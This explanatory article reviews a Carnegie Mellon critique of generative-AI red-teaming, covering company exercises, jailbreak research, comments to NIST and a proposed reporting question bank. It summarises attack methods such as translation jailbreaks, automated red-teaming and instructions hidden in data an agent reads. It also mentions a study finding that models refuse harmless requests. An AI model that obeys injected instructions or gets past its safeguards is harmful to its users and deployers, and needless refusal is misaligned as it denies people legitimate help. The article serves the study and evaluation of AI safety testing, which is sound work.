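# Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton's Carnegie Mellon critique of generative AI red-teaming

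## What AI red-teaming is and why five Carnegie Mellon researchers examined it

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults. Testers might try to get a chatbot to reveal private data, write a scam email or insult a customer, then report what worked so that the developer can fix it. In 2023, governments and AI companies began to present red-teaming as a main answer to worries about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or other content. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, five Carnegie Mellon University researchers (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the practice could address those worries. They concluded that red-teaming finds real faults, but that developers and researchers define and report it too loosely for it to serve as a general assurance of safety.

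### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the US military's Cold War exercises of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran some of these simulations for the armed forces. Feffer and colleagues, drawing on histories by Zenko and Abbass, trace the underlying idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion.

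Security professionals then adopted the vocabulary. Their red teams attack a building or computer network as a real intruder would, often without warning the defenders, and a blue team tries to keep them out. AI developers borrowed the term from security, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how much its meaning changed. Attacking a language model, the kind of AI system that generates text, may involve no hacking, and people mostly just type messages to it. In August 2023 thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in an event co-hosted by the White House. One of the challenges was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number.

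A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. It can be as simple as translating a request the model refused in English into a language that its safety training hardly covered. CSET reports that some experts think this kind of work is more like stress-testing software than traditional red-teaming. CSET also worries that a definition limited to prompts leaves out theft of the model and tampering with its training data. A developer could therefore test prompts for months and still not know whether the model is secure.

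Red-teaming is often confused with other kinds of testing. Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. In a benchmark test, engineers give the chatbot a fixed set of questions, say a thousand about accounts and fees, and score the answers by a fixed rule so they can compare the result with another model's. In a penetration test, the bank hires specialists who try to get from the chat window to the server behind it and read another customer's records. An auditor works from stated criteria and might check whether the chatbot complies with the law on discrimination in lending and whether the bank keeps the records it should. A red team acts as someone who means harm would, using whatever works. Its members might spend an afternoon getting the chatbot, message by message, to write a convincing fraud email in the bank's own style.

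These borders are less firm than they look in the example. Feffer and colleagues draw on security research in which the red team models an adversary and maps weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers actively look for vulnerabilities. Many security firms instead distinguish the two by whether the defenders know that an attack is coming. Wood and Duggan, two security researchers whom Feffer and colleagues cite, insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit" because people who think of it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. Benchmarks usually accompany red-teaming, and developers whose exercises Feffer and colleagues studied had also scored their models for toxic language and for accuracy in answering questions.

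A red team's potential findings depend heavily on its threat model, which states what harm the testers fear, who might cause it and what means that person has. For the bank, one threat model is a fraudster who wants account numbers and can use only the public chat window. Another is a disgruntled employee who can alter the documents the chatbot uses to answer questions. Testing for the employee threat requires different testers with different access, and the bank would learn almost nothing about that threat from a test that found no way for the fraudster to succeed.

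### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden brought the term "AI red-teaming" into federal policy on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which his successor later revoked. The order describes AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. Under this definition, dedicated teams usually do the testing and use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

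Words such as "often" and "most often" describe what testers commonly do but set no minimum. An afternoon of prompting by a company's own staff and six months of work by outside biologists could both count as red-teaming, provided each had some structure.

Feffer and colleagues list the questions the definition leaves open. Which behaviours and risks can red-teaming catch, and which should it catch? Who apart from the developers should take part, and with what resources? How should testers document and report the risks they find, and who manages those risks afterwards? Is red-teaming enough on its own to judge whether a system is safe, secure and trustworthy, and if not, what else is needed? They summarise these questions as whether red-teaming is "the stuff of policy", concrete enough to build rules around, or "the stuff of vibes". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading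 AI companies founded, had also written in 2023 of a "lack of clarity" about the term.

The order's brief definition is partly defensible, because a presidential definition has to be short and Biden left the detail to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines, including procedures and processes, for developers to red-team their systems. The order focused mainly on "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It also called for test environments and exempted AI components of national security systems from the guidelines. NIST said that testing had to go beyond performance and accuracy to reflect AI's growing risks to people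 and society. In December 2023, the agency asked the public for advice on red-teaming, watermarks for AI-generated content and standards for AI development.

A good deal depended on the answer, because the order also obliged companies to report to the government. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to hand over the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, with a description of what they had done to improve them. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any red-team results they had in four areas:

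- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities
- whether someone could use it to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

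The order did name some risks for the very largest models, so the researchers' first complaint applies less strongly there than to the general definition. But the interim list left out the discriminatory outputs that the definition mentions, and neither passage specified who should test, for how long, or what result would be good enough. NIST did eventually publish a good deal of work under the order. A list of that work, in a copy held by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), includes final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, and a first public draft on managing the misuse risk of dual-use models.

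### "Security theater"

In their subtitle, *Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, the researchers ask whether red-teaming is a cure-all or a set of measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The phrase "security theater" comes from Bruce Schneier, an American writer on computer security. Popik's *Security Theater*, an entry on a website about word origins, locates it on page 38 of Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), where Schneier wrote of countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality".

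The phrase "security theater" was first applied to precautions introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a 2022 essay on his blog, Schneier recalls several of them: identity checks at office doors, although terrorists have identity cards too; random bag searches in subway stations, which an attacker can avoid by going to the next station; and the airport limit on containers of liquid, although passengers can combine small bottles after the checkpoint. For the phrase, Feffer and colleagues cite a 2014 article in *The Atlantic* by E. Levenson about the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers in the United States, rather than Schneier.

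Schneier has not always used the term "security theater" in the same way. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, reserves it for measures that do nothing to improve actual security. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, was more forgiving, and gave the example of a hospital that fastened radio tags to newborn babies' ankles to prevent abduction. By his figures, the United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years, or roughly one for every 375,000 births, so the tags could prevent very few. But they could calm parents whose fear far exceeded the risk, and Schneier thought that was worth the price of a cheap bracelet. He objected to politicians or companies using security theater to make people feel safer than they are.

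In a later paper, John Kelsey and Schneier blamed much security theater on unequal knowledge, since people who do not understand security take comfort from cosmetic measures. Few legislators or customers can inspect a language model. If two companies announce that they have red-teamed their chatbots, an outsider can't easily tell a thorough exercise from a token one unless the companies also publish what they did. Feffer and colleagues said that using red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verge[s] on" security theater. They did not say this about the testing itself.

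### The authors and their questions

Hoda Heidari studies the ethical and social side of machine learning, especially fairness and accountability. Carnegie Mellon University's profile page, *Hoda Heidari*, lists her as a co-leader of the university's Responsible AI Initiative and an assistant professor of ethics and computational technologies, with appointments in the machine learning department and the institute for software and society. She chaired the law and policy panel when the authors brought experts together to discuss their findings.

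Zachary Lipton sat on the panel about industry practice. He was both an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon and chief scientific officer of Abridge, which sells AI software for writing up medical visits.

Heidari and Lipton had already worked with Michael Feffer, the lead author. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), the three examined the danger that an AI system built to follow human values ends up following those of the majority. With Michael Skirpan, they also surveyed "participatory" machine learning, in which the people a system affects have a say in its design. They return to both interests in the red-teaming paper, where the five researchers repeatedly ask whose values the testers apply and who gets to be a tester. Anusha Sinha came from the university's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. Wesley Deng had studied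 how companies involve ordinary users in auditing algorithms and how engineers and other staff work together on fairness.

Feffer, Sinha, Lipton and Heidari posted the first version on 29 January 2024, three months after Biden signed the order and while NIST was still working on its guidelines. Deng joined them for the second version, in May. They posted the final text on 27 August, and the paper appeared in October in the proceedings of the yearly AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The researchers disclose funding from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, PwC, JP Morgan Chase and Abridge, and from the US Department of Defense through the Software Engineering Institute.

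They organised their evidence around five groups of questions:

- Definition and scope: what do the people running the exercise mean by red-teaming, and what would count as success?
- Object: which model are they testing, at what stage of its life, and can the testers or the public see how it works inside?
- Criteria: what is the threat model, and which risks might the exercise have missed?
- Evaluators: who are the testers, and how much time, computing power, expertise and access do they have?
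- Outcomes: what did the exercise produce, how much of it became public, what fixes followed, and what other tests had the developer run?

The researchers applied these questions to 104 research papers and to six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, which they found by searching for reports and news stories. They then checked their conclusions against comments NIST had received and the discussion at their expert workshop.

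The authors used only public evidence on company practice, and they acknowledge that this limits them. Companies may run tests that they never describe, and the authors allow that private red-teaming may work well. The method can show that published accounts leave out the threat model or the testers' hours, but not that nobody inside the company wrote them down. On this evidence, a company that tests thoroughly and publishes little will look much like one that hardly tests at all.

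## What the paper found in company exercises, research papers and public comments

### Six exercises and three kinds of team

Feffer and colleagues worked from published accounts, so their six exercises include only tests that someone chose to publicise. For four of the six, they relied partly on the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a brief in which the companies describe their own work. They do not present the six as typical. The testing teams consisted of handpicked experts, crowds or language models.

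Experts tested Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Microsoft had dozens of its security and responsible-AI specialists probe Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, for hundreds of hours before launching it. OpenAI spent more than six months red-teaming GPT-4 and using the results to improve it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*. The Claude 2 exercise focused on national security. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months, on an interface without the monitoring tools the company uses on its public products.

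Crowds did the testing in two cases. One is listed as "Claude 1" but involved research models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to chat with these models and try to make them say harmful things, which produced 38,961 attempts. The other was the DEF CON event, where 2,244 people tried 21 challenges on models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had a 50-minute session, according to OODA Loop's *AI Village* (2023).

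At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the whole red-teaming process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A large language model, Gopher, wrote half a million questions, and a chatbot running on Gopher answered them. A smaller model trained on examples of offensive chat then flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. Feffer and colleagues write that this kind of testing usually requires full access to a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. This overstates the access needed to the model under test, because Perez and colleagues designed their method to work without access to its parameters.

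### Short sessions and easy harms

Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while testing in two of the other cases lasted six to seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues argue that the short time pushed crowds toward harms that were quick to produce, and that harder ones may have gone untested.

One of the two figures counts minutes per task and the other counts calendar months. At DEF CON, 2,244 people had 50 minutes each, or roughly 1,900 hours of testing in total. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have put in as many as 3,900 hours, if each set of five conversations took half an hour. The six months with biosecurity experts took little more than 150 hours. Some crowdworkers also did much more than a brief session, since about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attempts, more than 600 conversations each.

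Ganguli and colleagues blame the way they paid people. Anthropic recruited most of its testers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who finished faster earned more per hour. Some workers kept reusing a single fill-in-the-blank request for insults.

Something similar happened at DeepMind with a model writing the questions instead of people. Perez and colleagues trained the model with rewards for drawing offensive replies, and the most heavily rewarded version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The model was under no time pressure, but the reward favoured repeating what had already worked. Longer sessions alone would therefore probably not broaden a search. Organisers would also have to stop rewarding repeats of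 the same easy success.

The time limit is a better explanation for DEF CON, where contestants picked challenges from a board and competed for points. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Any given attempt was probably less likely to work, since contestants submitted 2,702 results from more than 17,000 conversations and presumably chose their best. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser advises future hosts to cap the number of messages in the easier challenges so that players try more approaches.

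Some harms went untested. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models were trained partly on Python code. Anthropic's staff also found a type of attack that is missing from the crowd's data. The researchers had kept their instructions open to encourage creativity. They thought mentioning code might have led testers to request malicious programs, but they did not know how much direction to give. Feffer and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Specific instructions steer testers toward what the organisers already expect, while vague ones may produce findings with little bearing on real use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined the wording of such instructions.

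All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. For example, Anthropic had earlier found, using a fixed set of test inputs, that showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made its output less toxic. But when live crowdworkers tested the models, those given the examples did no better than those without them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs may have been less hostile than people are. A developer who relied on the fixed inputs would have trusted a safeguard that gave little protection against someone trying to get round it.

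How much harm a red team finds also depends on who judges the answers. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attempts again. On a five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. With agreement this low, a small difference between two models' attack success rates may reflect who did the rating.

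Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, later ran a much longer contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Over a month, people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for $171,800 in prizes, but the organisers still chose the targets, a list of 44 harmful behaviours. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), DEF CON's organisers concentrated their 2024 event on how to report flaws in a single model, instead of collecting one-off prompts against many, as they had before.

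### What the companies disclosed and did

The testers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases: GPT-4, Gopher and the Claude 1 research models. Only Anthropic's crowdwork produced a full public dataset, with all 38,961 attempts. There is good reason for secrecy in some cases, since Anthropic could hardly publish the information about weapons that biosecurity experts had obtained from its models.

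The count has also changed. DEF CON's organisers had agreed with the companies to wait six months before disclosing anything, and Feffer and colleagues posted their first version before the six months were up. The organisers published a report in 2024 and made the conversations available, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Microsoft also published more in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which includes the company's scheme for describing threats, eight lessons and five case studies.

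No one gave the full cost of an exercise. Organisers tended to disclose what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts or computing. Feffer and colleagues point out that a cost figure is much safer to publish than a working attack. An outside group that wants to run its own test needs to know whether the test will cost thousands of dollars or millions.

None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release a model. Developers instead made or proposed fixes, such as further training, but often described them in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. The researchers doubt that internal teams would ever recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to launch. Outside testers might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it.

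None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this is limited evidence because only three of them, on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2, were pre-launch tests of a product that the company might have held back. The Gopher and Claude 1 exercises were research into testing methods, and DEF CON's contestants had no say over anyone's product. The paper's selection method could also have missed models that a company quietly cancelled after a bad result, since there would probably have been no launch report or news story for the researchers to find.

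### The 104 research papers

The researchers searched five online libraries and search engines, including Google Scholar, for the terms "red-teaming", "ai red-teaming", "jailbreak" and "llm jailbreak". They added papers they already knew or found through references, then sorted all 104 by method and type of risk.

Heidari and Lipton's paper groups red-teaming methods into four categories. In manual testing, which the paper calls "brute-force", people write the inputs and judge the outputs. In manual testing with AI help, an AI model writes some of the inputs or looks for errors in the outputs. In algorithmic search, a program starts from one input and keeps changing it until the model fails. In a targeted attack, researchers attack one part of a system, such as a step in its training.

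| Method | Dissentive risk | Consentive risk | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Manual with AI help | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Targeted attack | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

The papers also assume different attackers. Some consider a person who can only type messages to the model, while others consider someone who can tamper with its training or pay for a great deal of computing. Two papers can therefore report successful attacks on the same model but describe quite different dangers.

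Feffer and colleagues take the variety of methods as evidence that nobody agrees on what red-teaming is, and write that researchers described all of these methods as red-teaming. But some of the variety comes from which papers they chose to include. They included the jailbreaking literature because its techniques seemed "similar in spirit" to red-teaming, and the 104 papers also cover defences against jailbreaks and a set of tests for software that detects hate speech. The comments to NIST confirm that people disagree over definitions, but this selection of papers makes the disagreement look greater than it is.

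Two of the authors independently identified the main themes from notes on the papers and exercises. They give no figure for how closely they agreed, so readers can't tell how often a second person would have sorted the papers differently. This uncertainty matters most for the risk categories. Readers can still challenge individual decisions, because the authors list every paper's category in an appendix and link to a spreadsheet of notes.

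### Dissentive and consentive risk

The paper defines a dissentive risk as one whose definition and seriousness people may dispute, such as hate speech. A consentive risk is one that people agree is unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues place real risks on a spectrum between the two and say their categories imply no moral judgement. Yet they conclude from the counts that "undue effort" has gone into behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts, taking attention away from consentive risks.

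The researchers class bomb-making instructions as dissentive because similar information appears on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. They think people who test models with such requests are mainly showing that a safeguard fails, since many developers say their models should refuse. This is a reasonable explanation of why the requests are so common. But almost everyone agrees that bombing people is wrong, so the dispute is over whether a given answer would help a bomber, which is partly a question of fact. Ganguli and colleagues said they could not judge such answers properly without knowledge of weapons. Disputes about hate speech are more often about values, and an expert cannot settle them by checking whether the output works. The word "dissentive" covers both kinds of dispute, although they call for different testers.

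The researchers classify phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal passwords and other information, as a consentive risk. Yet companies routinely send their own staff simulated phishing emails as security training. The text might be identical to a criminal's, and the difference is who sends it and whether the employer has agreed. By the paper's definition, either phishing text should count as dissentive or the consentive risk is the fraud rather than the text. Even private data can be hard to classify. In one group of 916 attempts to extract personal information, Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the addresses the models gave appeared to be invented. If someone lives at an invented address, the output can cause them trouble even though the model has not leaked their data.

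These cases suggest that the categories apply better to uses than to outputs. A threat model that names the sender, the recipient and the purpose would settle most of the cases, but testers often leave those details out. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of red-teamers, found that they often neglected context and rarely considered whom their results would apply to. Only three participants reported developing tests for conversations of more than one message.

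Even with perfect categories, the counts could not show that researchers had misdirected their effort. A search for "jailbreak" finds papers about getting past refusals, which need requests that the model will refuse, and insults and bomb-making instructions are convenient examples. If the same method would also get a model to write a phishing email, developers can learn about both kinds of risk from the paper, whatever its category. Researchers who study privacy leaks or insecure code may use other words for their work, so this search would tend to miss them. The number of papers also doesn't measure the hours or money behind each one, and Heidari and Lipton never say what the right proportion would be.

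Heidari and Lipton have better evidence in a study by Röttger and colleagues, which found that some models refuse harmless requests, in one case a question about buying a can of Coke. Such refusals are a direct drawback of training a model to avoid anything that resembles a contested harm, and this evidence does not depend on how anyone sorts the 104 papers. The counts support only the narrower claim that most papers these search terms found, up to early 2024, had tested models on harms whose boundaries people dispute.

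### The comments to NIST

NIST's request for advice drew replies from individuals, civil society groups, companies, universities and government bodies. Individuals and civil society groups sent the most. Many of the individuals wrote short, angry comments about AI companies training on artists' work without consent, which has little to do with red-teaming. Small companies often used their replies to promote products that NIST might buy or recommend.

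Many companies and civil society groups agreed in their comments to NIST that the executive order had left red-teaming vague, and they asked for a clear standard. Google called the catch-all use of the term "confusing and potentially counter-productive". Meta wanted NIST to collect examples of good practice. The companies' requests are some of the strongest support for the paper's argument, because these companies already did red-teaming and had less reason than outside critics to call it ill-defined.

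OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, also asked NIST to distinguish model-level from system-level testing. OpenAI said it retested ChatGPT when it changed the interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their work is mainly about models, so readers can learn less from it about faults that appear only when a company connects a model to its data and other software.

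The sharpest disagreement was over outside testers. Google asked for flexible guidelines and said that NIST should call for outside testers only when necessary and technically feasible. It didn't explain how to judge either condition. Intel wanted companies to start with technical AI experts and professional red-teamers, then add specialists in other fields as needed, to control costs. Mozilla called for independent audits and red-teaming, and for tools to help outsiders do this work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, asked for testers with jailbreaking experience to work alongside subject experts, and for red teams that represent a system's expected users.

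Feffer and colleagues read the companies' comments as reluctance and an attempt to deflect responsibility. This reading has some merit, but Google had supplied both a model and the laptops for DEF CON a few months earlier. It was evidently willing to let strangers attack its model at an event whose terms it had helped to negotiate, but it resisted a general requirement. It is also hard to judge how widely other companies shared this view, because the researchers counted comments by type of sender but describe positions with words such as "many" and "often". They also list the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, both private business associations, as examples of government agencies.

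Google also proposed that companies should have time to fix a flaw before anyone reports it publicly, which is normal in computer security and close to what DEF CON's organisers had agreed. But it also said that many flaws need never become public unless users have to take action or someone has maliciously exploited the flaw and affected them. Under that rule, a company could fix a serious flaw badly and tell no one, and outsiders would have no way to check the repair.

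## Why the authors warned of security theater, and the standards they asked for

In four steps, Feffer and colleagues argue that a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model cannot support a general claim of safety.

Each red-teaming exercise covers only a few of the harms a model could cause. A team that gets a model to write abuse may not discover that it also writes convincing phishing emails. Some problems do not show up in any attack on a single model. If most large employers screened applicants with the same model, one quirk could shut an applicant out of all of them, a danger related to what researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming cannot capture monoculture or the environmental impact of generative AI.

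Red teams also lack agreed rules on scope and method. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the paper cites, 98% of respondents agreed that leading labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Such broad agreement is easier to reach when respondents can each have a different kind of exercise in mind.

Published red-teaming reports leave out information readers need to judge the testing. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would want to know which harms nobody tested for, so the researchers ask companies to list the significant risks they knowingly did not test for.

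Companies rarely show that their fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the weaknesses persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after Nasr and colleagues got it to reveal its training data, but only once they had published their findings, 90 days after telling the company. Developers seldom mention alternatives to further training, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs or declining to deploy it.

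A company could say it had done red-teaming without revealing what it found or fixed. The researchers warn that this would turn the practice into an "approval-stamping process".

Better practice could solve the last three problems but not the first, because even a perfectly documented exercise covers only what its testers tried. The paper therefore criticizes treating red-teaming as a cure-all, but the researchers still want companies to do it, alongside audits and assessments of a system's likely effects on people.

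### What companies do in private

Companies may test far more than they publish, and the researchers changed their abstract to allow for this. In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues wrote that treating red-teaming as a panacea came close to security theater. By August they had added that industry "may effectively apply red-teaming and other strategies behind closed doors", and that their criticism was based on public definitions of red-teaming.

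Elsewhere they became more confident. In the January introduction, they wrote that the public framing of red-teaming "appears" to reassure regulators more than it offers a concrete solution. In August, they wrote that their work "shows" this, citing the comments to NIST and their expert workshop. Those sources show that companies and experts found the term unclear, but they are weak evidence that officials felt reassured. NIST's request for advice suggests that at least one agency did not consider the matter settled.

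Microsoft's account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, supports the objection about private testing. By October 2024 its red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, whereas Feffer and colleagues had one Microsoft exercise to study. In one operation, testers found that an AI video service used outdated software, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a malicious file. The service's developers updated the software and cut it off from the network. Microsoft also put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

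But Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. Only one of the five case studies, the video service, has a completed repair, and Microsoft does not report that anyone attacked the repaired version.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. Testing often started only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and furious managers eventually ordered the attacks to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because that was enough to avoid regulators' attention.

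The seventeen participants cannot represent the industry. Several worked at universities, and the researchers found some through earlier participants. Their accounts are weak evidence about Microsoft or OpenAI, but they do show that a company's private testing can be better or worse than its public image. Either way, tests that nobody has described give customers no reason to trust a product. The objection weakens any claim that companies test badly, but not the argument about public assurance.

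### The question bank and the reporting minimum

To make exercises easier to judge, Feffer and colleagues wrote a question bank for red teams to work through in three phases:

- **Before the exercise:** Which version of the model are the testers attacking, and what safeguards does it already have? What are the threat model and the specific vulnerability they want to find, and how much risk is acceptable? What would count as success? Who is on the team, what might they overlook, and what do they gain by taking part?
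- **During the exercise:** How much time and computing power do the testers have, and would a real attacker have about the same? What instructions, access, methods and automated tools do they get?
- **After the exercise:** Who can read the findings, and what justifies withholding any of them? What did the exercise cost, and did it succeed by the standard set at the start? Who will fix the problems, how will they check the fixes, and who holds them to account?

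For published reports, the researchers asked for at least four things:

- the resources the exercise consumed
- whether it succeeded, according to goals and measures set beforehand
- the steps taken to reduce the risks it found
- any other relevant or later evaluation of the same system

This minimum requires much less than the question bank. A company could meet it without identifying the testers or giving an example of what went wrong. The researchers present the question bank as a starting point and leave evaluating it and devising any scheme for scoring the answers to future work. They offer no evidence yet that teams who answer the questions find more faults.

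Fixed rules could make a red team worse at finding unexpected problems. Microsoft's testers, for instance, got a language model to accept a scammer's goals, then connected it to speech software so it could talk to victims. A checklist written a few years earlier probably wouldn't have included this. Microsoft wants red teams to standardize how they communicate their methods and findings, but warns that individual frameworks are often "overly restrictive".

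Ren and colleagues found rules that did narrow the search. One expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would reproduce sensitive terms from a list of 4,000 to 5,000. At a social media company, four team members each monitored a separate set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those keywords.

A keyword list gives testers things to try, while most of the question bank is for recording what they tried. The bank also lets a team say that it is searching broadly rather than for one particular fault. But a team looking for unexpected faults cannot name a specific vulnerability in advance or set an acceptable level of risk for it. And if companies must report success against their own goals, they have a reason to choose easy ones. Teams could avoid some of these problems by answering "not yet known" where that is true and recording how their plans change.

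### Checking a recent contest against the questions

The 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute is a good case for trying out the question bank, because the organisers published a long account of it, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and contestants tried to make it disclose records belonging to someone else. The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April, with new targets each week.

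| Question | What the organisers disclosed | Missing from the main text |
|---|---|---|
| What did people attack? | 22 models from eight companies, some of them unreleased; the rules and tools of sample agents | The safeguards each developer had already added |
| What was the threat model? | A hostile user, or someone who hides instructions in data the agent reads; 44 target behaviours | Why the organisers chose those 44 |
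| What counted as success? | Criteria for each behaviour | An acceptable level of risk |
| Who took part, and why? | Almost 2,000 people, competing for prizes | Their backgrounds and expertise |
| What did it consume? | About a month and $171,800 in prizes | Total cost and hours worked |
| What fixes followed? | None | Who would make them and how anyone would check them |
| What other tests were there? | A follow-up test of 19 models, using 4,700 selected attacks | Results of the developers' own tests |

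The organisers were most open about judging. Programs checked whether an agent had taken a forbidden action, and when that was not enough, three language models voted. Contestants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute. The organisers published some of the judges' mistakes. In one task, an attack was supposed to count only if the agent sold insulin above the legal price knowing that this was wrong. A contestant told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the price seem fair, and the automated judges still accepted the attack. Some of the more than 62,000 recorded successes therefore did not meet the contest's criteria.

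The question about incentives is also useful here because some prizes rewarded quantity and speed. That may have encouraged repetition, as pay per task had among Anthropic's crowdworkers. The organisers found attack templates that succeeded on many tasks and models with only small changes. A reader who did not know the prize rules might take a large number of successes for an equally large number of different weaknesses.

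The failure to report fixes matters more than the failure to report costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest and had models in it, so they could act on the results. The organisers could not repair other companies' models, but they could have asked the sponsors what they planned to change and published the replies. The organisers cite Feffer and colleagues among earlier work on tests they consider limited in scope, and do not use the question bank.

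The contest has since become a regular event. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, all about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads. Repeated rounds could show whether fixes work, provided the organisers try old attacks on new versions of the models.

### From a campus workshop to law

In February 2024, a few weeks after the paper's first version, Heidari presented the proposed standards at a Carnegie Mellon workshop held to help NIST with its guidelines. Elham Tabassi of NIST also spoke there. The white paper that followed, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), sets out Heidari's criteria in the same three phases as the question bank.

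Heidari went beyond the published list of questions by asking whether testers were examining the model alone or the whole system around it, and who could verify their reports. Heidari also asked whether a blue team would follow up with fixes, and warned against letting red-teaming replace a full risk management programme. Experts on the policy panel recommended that companies set up dedicated processes for disclosing faults, and suggested a central organisation to receive reports of them.

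NIST's guidance was looser. In its July 2024 profile on the risks of generative AI, NIST describes red teams made up of experts, members of the public or both, and notes that results depend on the team's background and expertise. But the profile is voluntary and does not require a particular team, length of exercise or form of report.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement that companies report red-team results to the government. The order's definition of red-teaming remained in the research literature. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a very similar working definition and repeats the worry that some red-teaming is more for show than for protection.

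The clearest legal duty now comes from the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers must describe any internal or external red-teaming in their technical files and include evaluation results. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The duties cover a good part of what Feffer and colleagues asked for, but the files are for regulators, so customers and outside researchers may never see them.

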